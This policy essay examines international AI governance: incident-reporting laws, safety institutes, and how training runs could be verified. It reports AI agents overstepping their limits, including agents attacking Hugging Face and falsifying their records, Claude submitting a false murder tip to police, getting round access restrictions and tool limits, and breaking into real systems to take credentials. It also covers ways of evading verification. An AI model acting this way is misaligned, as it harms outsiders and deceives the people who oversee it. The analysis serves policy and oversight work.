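The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and auditors can certify a company against it. It doesn't include a method for testing whether a model can break into a hospital's computer systems. An ISO standard usually takes about three years, so if a committee had started on such a test when the leaders signed the call, it would finish around September 2029. Each country's standards body has one vote in ISO, so Kenya's vote counts as much as Germany's, but countries that can afford to send experts to the meetings tend to do most of the drafting.

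In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission recognises a standard, authorities presume that a company meeting it complies with the law. For the most powerful general-purpose models, companies can use the code of practice to show compliance until a standard exists. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

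The network of AI safety institutes can move faster, because its members run tests themselves. Ten countries and the EU agreed on the idea in the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). None of the ten was in Africa or Latin America. The statement listed steps that they "may" take, such as joint evaluations, but required none of them. Kenya had joined by the time the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. Joint tests have been the network's most visible work. In a 2025 exercise, members tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, and found that safeguards were often slightly weaker outside English, which an institute working only in English would have missed.

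The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has done more on incidents. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 items of information. It also runs a public monitor that sorts AI news into "AI incidents", in which harm has happened, and "AI hazards", in which harm is plausible. An entry from April, *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (OECD, 2026), is classed as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm. This distinction would be useful in law because it gives near misses a separate category. But the monitor relies on news articles, so it can't include what a company keeps to itself.

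The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. It produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which already asks companies to share information about incidents. Companies can publish answers to a questionnaire on how they follow the code, and the OECD collects these answers. Marte Ingul, Norway's state secretary for digitalisation, spoke to the process's wider Friends Group of countries in Japan in March 2026. In her speech, *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, Ingul (2026) said, "Principles without implementation are decoration." She accepted that fragmented national requirements are a real burden for companies, and she wanted the group to develop common tools and share "what failed and what works". Six months later, Norway's prime minister launched the call, which asks governments to "further develop"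 this work.

### What counts as a serious incident

Unlike the signatories, lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have had to define a serious incident.

| Rules | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
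| EU code of practice | The same harms, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Companies that follow the code, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
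| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Close to California's list | Large developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

A near miss generally doesn't count as an incident. Under the AI Act, an incident has to lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms. California makes one exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts even if nobody is hurt, but the behaviour must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and must not have happened in a test designed to bring it out.

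That last condition sensibly spares companies from having to report every successful test. But neither the EU nor California excuses harm to outsiders merely because it began in an evaluation. The EU does exempt testing before a model goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. Lawyers could dispute whether that exemption covers a closed test that accidentally reaches the real world.

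The attack on Hugging Face is the event that most closely matches the leaders' reason for the call. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Counting from that date, the code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches would have ended on 25 July. OpenAI could object that most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, but the rest ran on a public one. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the attack is reportable only if it fits the exception for deception. Some of the agents falsified their records, but it is arguable whether that showed enough catastrophic risk to qualify. If it did, the deadline was 4 August.

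### The false tip in Philadelphia

The false murder tip is a much smaller case, but it shows the limits of the rules more clearly. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases. The model filled in the site's form as if it might have information about a murder listed there. Rosenberg (2026) writes in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that it posed as someone with knowledge of the case.

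The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date as 7 October. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay was 81 days, closer to three months than two.

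Anthropic found most of its cases by searching old transcripts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). The company began the review in July with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. It later added tests in which Claude was meant to have access, looking first for incidents as serious as the break-ins it had already disclosed and then, after finding none, for milder ones. The search was still going on in October.

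Two days after informing the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts the behaviour into four kinds. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms that it should not have, accessed data restricted by a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. The company considered all of this much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

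No law in the table clearly required any of these steps for the tip. The AI Act would have required any of them only if the tip had caused one of the listed harms, but it sat in a spam folder and caused none. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model and may not count as a model with systemic risk. If the tip had done serious harm, and Anthropic had discovered it on the day the company told the police, the code would have given Anthropic until 22 October to report it.

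California's law would not have required a report either, but for a different reason. Claude deceived the police, and the exception covers only a model that deceives its developer. California would also have to establish that training Haiku 4.5 took enough computing power for it to count as a frontier model. If the case had met both conditions, the deadline would again have been 22 October. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 10 October, but its law had not taken effect.

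The European answer would be much less certain if the form had belonged to the Dutch police, the spam filter had failed, and detectives had questioned an innocent man because of the tip. That questioning could breach EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and the model would have indirectly led to it. The same questioning in Philadelphia probably wouldn't count, even though Claude would have behaved in exactly the same way, because American police have no duties under EU law.

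All these dates count from 7 October, although Anthropic probably knew about the tip a little earlier, since it had a report ready two days later. The larger problem is that the deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved. A company that searches its records after three months can still report on time, and one that never searches may have nothing to report. The 81 days that angered the police would therefore not have broken any deadline. A useful common standard would also specify how often companies must search their records.

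The US government responded with a much broader demand. A few days after Anthropic's report, a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Another Anthropic case, in which a test model had submitted visa applications, prompted the demand. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of them is to build a reporting system that gives early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. But Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, also cites a White House account that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October.

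The false tip would very likely fall under this demand, but the demand came too late to apply to it. The regime with the widest definition has the weakest legal basis and no fixed deadline. It is also national, so a Dutch official would learn of an incident through it only if Washington chose to pass the report on.

A definition can also be too wide. If a serious incident meant any case of a model acting outside its limits, a case involving a link shortener would trigger the same procedure as a break-in, and officials would soon stop reading the reports. A better rule would require a report within days when outsiders suffer harm or a model enters their systems, and a regular summary of the milder cases, with numbers. The false tip would belong in the summary, though Anthropic should still have told the police as soon as it found out.

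### Why companies and governments hold reports back

A company that reports an incident gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. The report may also show attackers where a weakness is before anyone has repaired it. Anthropic gave this risk as one reason for not naming the organisations in its October report, and the organisations had also asked not to be named. The public knows about the Philadelphia case because the police chose to publish it.

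Reputation is harder to deal with. Anthropic searched its records and told people what it had found, and newspapers then ran stories about Claude and grieving families. A competitor that never searched would have had less bad press that October. As long as disclosure is mostly voluntary, the public will hear most about the companies that look hardest, and may conclude that their models are the worst.

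Even a willing company chooses what to disclose. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, so nobody can work out how common the behaviour was. Anthropic had disclosed more a month earlier. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's researchers scanned about 481 million transcripts, and that a first automatic pass marked 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude. The researchers found four cases of unauthorised access to real systems and no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would still give a misleading rate, because many of the transcripts probably come from runs that had no internet access.

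If a company doesn't report an AI incident, outsiders can't easily discover it themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations affected by the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July had noticed anything before Anthropic told them. In one break-in, Claude published a software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One of these was a security company's malware scanner, which Claude used to obtain the company's credentials. A school or town hall would have little chance of noticing a break-in that a security company missed.

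Sharing incident reports could also have prevented some incidents. All four break-ins happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The partner's other customers would have wanted to know about this. One break-in dated from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

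Governments have their own reasons to keep incidents quiet. A ministry may not want to admit that an AI agent got through its visa forms, and an intelligence service won't describe an accident with a hacking tool that it still uses. California exempts companies' incident reports from public records requests and will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. This makes it easier for companies to be frank, but it gives foreign governments very little to work with. None of these laws really provides for the sharing requested in the call.

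### Lessons from aircraft and reactors

Aviation keeps learning from accidents and mistakes separate from assigning blame. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, the country where an accident happens investigates it to prevent future accidents, and the countries that registered, designed or built the aircraft may take part. American pilots can also report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation authority normally waives the penalty.

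The waiver protects the pilot's licence but not the airline from claims by the families of crash victims. An AI version should likewise protect engineers who report a problem but leave the company liable for the damage, because immunity would let companies escape responsibility just by reporting the problem.

Under a convention adopted a few months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, a country must immediately notify its neighbours and the International Atomic Energy Agency if a nuclear accident could send harmful radiation across a border. Countries share lessons from smaller events through a confidential system, and a public scale from 1 to 7 shows how serious an event is. A similar scale would help with AI, because headlines can describe both a spam tip and an attack by 700 agents as a model "going rogue".

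AI incidents are harder to detect than accidents in aviation or nuclear power. People notice a plane crash, and instruments abroad picked up the radiation from Chernobyl, but a break-in by an AI agent may be visible only to the company that holds the transcripts. Anonymity is also harder to protect. There are thousands of airline pilots but only a handful of developers of leading models, so a report about one of those models practically names the company. Sharing the details can also be riskier, because criminals can use a description of a working jailbreak the same day, whereas a description of a faulty valve is of little use to most of them.

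Aviation also has treaty rules on who may investigate an accident. If an AI agent running in California hacked into a Dutch hospital's computer systems, no comparable treaty would entitle Dutch investigators to join the inquiry. METR had access to OpenAI's offices for six days because OpenAI allowed it.

### What access would cost and who would gain

Scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation cost very different amounts. Scientific capacity means having researchers and computing power in the country or access to them elsewhere. For expertise, it can be enough to have a specialist to phone. Trusted evaluation means having test results that the government is willing to act on, even if others produced them.

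A small institute would need roughly €5 million a year, with €3 million for twenty specialists (€150,000 each, including overheads) and €2 million for computing and secure premises. Ten regional institutes would then cost €50 million a year, less than half of the €120 million that the Dutch cabinet has set aside for a European AI project. The salaries are a guess, and the best testers can earn far more at an AI company. Tests may be expensive too. Showing that a model fails in one particular way no more than once in 10,000 runs takes 30,000 runs without a failure, which would cost €150,000 at €5 a run.

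A group of rich signatories would have more trouble finding staff than money, as even the European AI Office does. A new institute in Nairobi would also need agreements with the developers, however good its staff were.

Kenya, which belongs to the institute network, could gain a good deal from fairly cheap tests of models' safeguards. Kenyans use mobile payments for much of their daily business, so fraud in fluent Kiswahili is a more immediate danger there than many of the risks on the European list. Local testers can tell whether a model's safeguards work in Kiswahili or in the mix of Kiswahili and English that people write. The results would also be useful to companies, so Kenya could offer them in return for access.

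South Africa wasn't among the network's founding members, so it would benefit first from taking part in the joint tests. The country has large banks, strong universities and twelve official languages. Its banks will buy foreign models whatever the government does, and a supervisor who can read a test report critically is better placed than one who has to rely on the seller's claims. A shared institute for southern Africa would make more sense than a separate one in each country, but the governments would have to agree on what to test first.

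Singapore already has an institute, was a party to the Seoul statement and has helped to run joint tests, so it would more likely teach other countries than learn from them. It could gain recognition for its test results. If other governments accept them, a company can test once in Singapore and use the report elsewhere, which suits a small trading country well.

For all of them, "trusted" is the difficult word. Kenyan officials may reasonably hesitate to rely on an American or British institute that depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, particularly after the US government cut off access to two models in June. They would have more reason to trust a result if their own people had been present for the tests.

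### Whether wider evaluation spreads dangerous knowledge

Sharing some testing materials could help attackers. A question set about making a pathogen more infectious may contain answers they could use, and instructions for getting the most out of a model help them as well as testers. A model without safeguards is the most dangerous thing an evaluator handles. If fifty institutes held copies, a thief could steal one from the institute with the weakest security.

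Most of the information countries need isn't dangerous to share. A government can learn that a model gives real help with cyberattacks without seeing a working attack. Methods of testing for fraud, bias or weak safeguards in Kiswahili mainly help defenders, so publishing them carries little risk. The sensible arrangement is to share results and ordinary methods widely, and to run the tests for weapons and advanced hacking in a few secure places.

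This would divide countries into those that run the most sensitive tests and those that have to accept the results. Hosting visiting staff would reduce the problem. A Kenyan or South African specialist could spend a year in a secure laboratory helping to run the tests. The material would stay in the laboratory, but the specialist would go home able to judge the next report.

Accidents also happen in secure laboratories. Anthropic mentions an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute, among the most experienced institutes in the world, reported from its testing of Claude Mythos 5. The laws in California and New York require developers to report incidents, and the AI Act does the same for developers of general-purpose models. If governments add evaluators in every region, they should ask those evaluators to report their own incidents as well.

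## An international institution that sets standards and enables verification

An institute in Nairobi or The Hague can test the models that companies hand over, but it needs other states' cooperation to find out whether a company abroad is training a stronger one. In the last demand of the call, as the President of the Republic of Finland published it, the signatories ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states. They don't name those mechanisms or say whether the institution would need a treaty, who would pay for it or what it would verify.

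The last gap is the most awkward because it's hard to judge whether verification is feasible when there is no specific rule to verify. One workable rule, which the call doesn't contain, would require developers to declare every training run of more than 10^26 operations and let outsiders evaluate the model before anyone uses it. A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, and an operation is a single addition or multiplication. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold to define frontier models.

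### The Panel and the Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution that members adopted without a vote, established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It limits both to the non-military domain.

The Panel assesses existing research. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. According to the Inquirer, Guterres picked them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the US government objected that the process was not transparent. The members write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add briefs on single themes, such as their September warning about loss of control. They have no right to enter a company's premises, demand its records or test its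 models. METR learned far more about the July attack in six days at OpenAI's offices than the Panel could have learned under its mandate.

The Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies and other organisations that lasts up to two days a year. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The meeting resulted in a summary by the two co-chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs saw agreement emerging on AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the need for cooperation. None of these points concerns verification or a new institution.

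Finlay and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the Dialogue's discussions on safety. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they complain that scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks. They want a formal channel that brings the Panel's evidence into the negotiations before the next Dialogue in May 2027, and a common baseline for safety that the UN would assemble from existing frameworks. They also want a trust fund so that poorer countries can take part. The General Assembly gave neither the Panel nor the Dialogue its own budget. It told the secretary-general to support them "within existing resources" and invited donations.

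The next Dialogue matters more than the first, because its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both bodies, after which the General Assembly may decide the bodies' future. Tony Oweke, who helped create them as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, expects no chance to strengthen them before that review, in 2027 or 2028. But as he points out in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), members can propose resolutions at any time, so the signatories of the call could have drafted one.

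### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty requires its parties to keep the use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They report to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors.

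The convention was not in force in October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, but only the EU had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, three from Council of Europe members, and the EU isn't a member. Norway signed it on the first day but had not ratified it two years later, when its prime minister asked the UN to explore an institution. Canada, Iceland and Moldova, which also signed both texts, had not ratified it either.

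The convention would also cover frontier AI poorly. Each party may choose whether to apply the obligations to private companies or use "other appropriate measures", and national security activities fall outside the treaty (European Commission, 2025). Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. So for the eight EU countries that signed the call, the convention adds little to the testing duties they already have.

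### Three older institutions as models

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the usual model for inspection. Countries that have given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors compare the declarations with what they find, take samples, and install seals and cameras. If they can't account for some of the material, the agency's board can report the country to the Security Council.

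The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research and doesn't inspect anything. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to disown the findings. The UN's AI panel is closely modelled on the IPCC but doesn't need that approval, so it can publish a warning within weeks of an attack, though governments can dismiss it more easily.

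The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for aircraft, crews and airports. A country that can't follow a standard has to notify the others of the difference. National authorities license the airlines and certify the planes, and ICAO audits whether those authorities are capable of doing so. This arrangement comes closest to what the signatories mean by an institution that can "enable" verification, since national bodies still do most of the checking.

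| Body | Sets standards | Enables verification | Convenes states |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes, mostly voluntary safety standards | Yes, with its own inspectors | Yes, through a board that can turn to the Security Council |
| IPCC | No | No | Only to run the panel and approve its reports |
| ICAO | Yes, and countries must report differences | Yes, by auditing national authorities | Yes, through its assembly and council |
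| UN panel on AI | No | No | No |
| Global Dialogue | No | No | Yes, for up to two days a year |
| Council of Europe convention | Broad legal duties, once in force | Only through the parties' own reports | Yes, once in force |

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has the formal design that best fits the call. But its audits are useful because nearly every country already has an aviation authority with legal powers over airlines. Very few countries have a similar authority for AI developers.

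### Carney's body and other proposals

Mark Carney's model for an international body comes from finance. When G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies on 17 June 2026, Altman proposed a forum where countries could agree on standards, and Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, according to an OpenAI executive cited in Hemmadi (2026), *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*. By September, Carney was proposing his own "technology stability" body, the Wall Street Journal reported.

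Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. The board brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from about 25 jurisdictions, including the United States and China. It is not based on a treaty, and its decisions are not legally binding. It works because its members run or supervise the regulators that can give banks orders at home, and because they review each other's rules. Every year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, which have to hold extra capital. A technology board could keep a similar list of developers whose models need outside evaluation.

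Such a board could set standards and convene states soon after it was founded. Verification would be harder, because most governments have no right to see an AI company's records, whereas bank regulators can read a bank's books whenever they like. Carney seems to have begun to address this problem. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) cites an AFP report that, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 November, he proposed methods for monitoring AI. The Canadian summary of his talks with Xi the day before mentions stronger cooperation but no mechanism or timetable.

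Other proposals differ mostly on who should belong. Wolf's *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) proposes a "technological disarmament pact" between the United States and China. At the G7 meeting, Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere described a consensus on aligning standards "between the democracies", and Amodei and Hassabis reportedly wanted Washington to lead. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that experts at a closed meeting in Ottawa preferred a coalition of middle powers, perhaps led by Canada. Guterres wants a framework for all countries. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he renewed his call on 23 November, and Al Jazeera reports that he wanted countries to agree within a year.

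The Security Council heard a mixture of these ideas on 23 September. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that let states assess frontier models and check each other. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks.

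The call assigns verification, standards and access to evaluation to one institution, but these functions call for different members. Verification needs the few countries that make the chips and run the largest data centres, while standards and access to evaluation concern every country that will use the models. Two institutions might be easier to found, with a small one handling verification and a broad one agreeing on standards.

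### What a verifier could check

Under the rule on runs above 10^26 operations, governments would declare their large data centres and the AI chips inside them. Companies would declare the dates, location and planned amount of computing for each large run, and later report the results of the evaluation. Anyone who wanted to cheat could lie about a declared site or leave a site undeclared.

Chips are the best place to start verification. Only a few companies design and manufacture the most advanced ones, so a register could begin with their sales records and serial numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which appear difficult to find. The register would miss smuggled chips and many of those sold before it began. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI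 chip, which the paper treats as a separate problem.

Satellite images can show a large data centre's building, cooling equipment and power lines. Inspectors can measure power, heat and network traffic from the edge of the site. A big training run tends to draw power day and night, while a service for customers is busiest when people are awake. But an operator who wants to hide a training run can mix the two, so these measurements can suggest that one is happening but not prove it.

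Inside the building, inspectors can count the chips and compare the company's logs with the electricity meter. To let them check the training run itself, the company could save copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the data it used in between. Inspectors would pick a stretch at random, repeat it and see whether they get the same weights. Small rounding differences between chips make an exact match difficult, and the inspectors would be handling the company's most valuable secrets.

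Secure hardware could reduce that exposure. A chip could sign a record of its own work, or have limits that prevent certain uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban large-scale training, proposes restricting how fast chips can exchange data with each other or with the rest of the data centre. Ordinary training needs thousands of chips in constant contact, but a small group of chips can answer customers' questions, so slow links would hinder training while still allowing that use. The draft assigns a technical body to develop better methods, which suggests that the present ones are not good enough.

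Meters can't detect some violations, such as managers skipping a test or falsifying a log, so inspectors learn of them only if someone reports them. A secret run on 100,000 chips would involve hundreds of engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom could report it. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who make such reports. Whistleblowing works worst in countries where informants risk prison, and it will become less effective everywhere as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people need to know about a run.

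| Method | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who holds how many chips | Feasible soon, because sellers already have much of the data |
| Satellites, power and heat | That a large data centre exists and is busy | Ready, but says little about the work inside |
| Counting chips and checking logs on site | That the declared chips are there and the logs are plausible | Technically ready, but inspectors need a right of entry |
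| Repeating parts of a run | That the declared run produced the declared model | Experimental |
| Limits or records built into chips | Whether chips do only permitted work | In development, and hard to add to chips already sold |
| Reports from staff | Secret runs, false logs and skipped tests | Ready where the law protects informants |

The last column is an estimate, because these methods have never been tested under an AI treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that most of them may be very difficult to make robust against highly capable AI, which a cheating state could use to look for their weaknesses.

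### A training run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a developer uses chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, achieves in practice. Ten thousand of them deliver 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 289 days

With 100,000 chips, it takes 29 days. A university with 500 chips would need almost 16 years.

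Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. The 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, about as much as half a million Dutch households. At $25,000 each, they cost $2.5 billion, not including the building. The smaller cluster would cost less, but it would still draw 14 megawatts and have to run for most of a year. Each would use about 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity in total. The chip seller and the grid operator will know about either cluster, and satellites would probably show the larger one during construction.

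Inspectors can use these figures to decide where to look. The same 100,000 chips could instead be used to answer customers' questions, so someone still has to visit the site. There are few enough sites of this size for a small team to visit them all.

Better algorithms weaken this inference over time. If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and 10,000 chips could train it in 32 days. After four years, 1,000 chips could train it in 36 days. Faster chips have much the same effect. An institution could keep lowering the amount of computing at which developers must declare a training run, but each reduction would cover more universities and ordinary companies that pose little danger.

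A developer can also spread the training run over many places. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would draw 7 megawatts apiece, which is normal for a data centre. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results every few seconds, which is impractical over long distances. Newer methods let each site work alone for a while between exchanges. For a model with 10^12 weights of two bytes each, an hourly exchange means sending 2 terabytes, or about 4.4 gigabits a second, which a fast business connection can handle. Power and traffic at any one site would reveal very little. Tracking the chips themselves makes sense because the developer still needs 100,000 of them in total.

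Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is harder to detect because it passes on part of the stronger model's ability with much less computing. If the copy takes 1 percent of the original run's computing, 1,000 chips can produce it in 29 days while using 1.4 megawatts. Inspectors could record the original run correctly and still not know about the copy. The company that owns the stronger model is more likely to notice, because distillation requires collecting a very large number of the model's answers.

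Verification of training runs can therefore show that a declared run took place and make a secret run of the largest size risky, but it can't show that a country has no dangerous model.

### Chips compared with uranium

Nuclear-style accounting is useful for the chips used to make a model but does almost nothing to track the finished model. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough that somebody could make a bomb, and inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing. A model with 10^12 weights fits on a drive the size of a paperback, and a thief can copy it without removing the original, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the theft.

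The intended use of uranium is also easier to identify than that of a chip. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons generally need about 90 percent, and instruments can measure the difference. The same chip can analyse hospital scans one week and train a hacking model the next. The restricted connections in the draft treaty are an attempt to create such a measurable difference, but they would fail if developers learned to train models well over slow links.

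*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses the comparison better, noting that the IAEA increasingly supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance and that governments already monitor many private commercial facilities continuously. Constant monitoring of a data centre would therefore not be a new kind of intrusion, even if it revealed less than it does in a nuclear plant.

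The politics of nuclear inspection are less encouraging, because compulsory inspections apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency would have to start with the countries that have the most powerful models, which are in the position of the nuclear powers. Nuclear inspectors also missed a weapons programme that Iraq hid until 1991, and the IAEA sought broader rights of access only after that.

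### Secrecy, slowness and concentrated power

Governments have good reason to distrust inspectors, since American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to spy on the country. AI companies fear that inspections could expose their model weights and methods. Inspectors could meet part of this objection by working on the company's premises and leaving with only a yes-or-no answer. That is enough for counting chips or checking the size of a training run, but much less satisfactory for an evaluation, where the details show whether the testers did their work properly.

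Military secrets are more difficult to deal with. An institution built on the Panel and the Dialogue would, like them, cover only non-military AI, so a state could move a forbidden training run to an army data centre. A register would still show how many chips a country had bought. If 60,000 were missing from civilian sites, other governments would at least know to ask where they were.

The best-supported objection is that international institutions take too long to set up. UN members agreed on a panel and a dialogue in September 2024, settled their terms 11 months later and held the first Dialogue in July 2026, even though these bodies can only write and talk. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, and it started work in July 1957. On that timetable, an institution proposed in September 2026 would open in about April 2030. By then, at the rate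 of progress assumed in the example, developers would need only a fiftieth of the computing power for the same ability.

Carney's model could be set up faster. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, by enlarging an existing forum. Governments could enlarge the network of AI safety institutes in the same way. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, whom Stokel-Walker also interviewed, wants the UN to concentrate on problems that cross borders and suggests starting with detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. Slowness is therefore a strong argument against waiting for a treaty with inspectors, but not against creating a board of regulators, which could meet next year.

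The worry about concentrated power applies most to secure hardware. If chips have built-in limits, whoever controls the limits can decide who trains a model. The Netherlands saw in June what one government can do through one supplier. An institution under American leadership, as Amodei and Hassabis reportedly wanted, might make that power permanent. Several countries could each hold part of the key, so that none could change the limits alone. The institution could also only establish facts and leave the decisions to states, which is roughly what the signatories describe.

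Power would also stay concentrated without an institution. Nighat Dad, who has served on a UN panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies and their home governments can slow AI development. A weak institution would give other countries information they don't have now, though it couldn't make a powerful state comply.

The signatories could test verification among themselves without waiting for the UN. A few of them could register the chips in data centres they help to fund and let each other's inspectors count the chips and check the logs. The Dutch government could offer the AI factory in Groningen for this. Such a trial would also fit the advice of the EU's scientific and ethics advisers. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published in November, they urged Europe to become better at evaluating AI independently of the companies that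 develop it. The trial would not uncover any violations, since these countries have little to hide, but it would show how many inspectors the work takes and which secrets the operators refuse to share.

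## Capability thresholds that would bring states together

The signatories want an institution to convene states when models cross capability thresholds, but they do not specify any thresholds or say who would judge whether a model has crossed one. They also do not call for any action after the states have met.

A working threshold needs a measure, a value on that measure, someone who decides when a model has reached it, and a response. The Dutch have all four for floods on the Rhine. Officials measure the water level at Lobith, near the German border, and the water boards send people to inspect the dikes when it reaches levels set in advance. Frontier AI has several possible measures, but none indicates danger as directly as the water level at Lobith does.

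### What governments could measure

| Measure | What it tracks | How a developer can game it | How early it warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | The resources that go into a model | Hide or split a run, or copy a stronger model's answers | Before training, if the developer declares its plans |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Particular harms, such as help with weapons | Use weak tests or interpret the results generously | After training, often just before release |
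| General benchmarks | Broad skill at questions and tasks | Train on similar questions | After training |
| Prediction loss | How well a model predicts text after the first stage of training | Make its predictions worse without making it less capable | During training |

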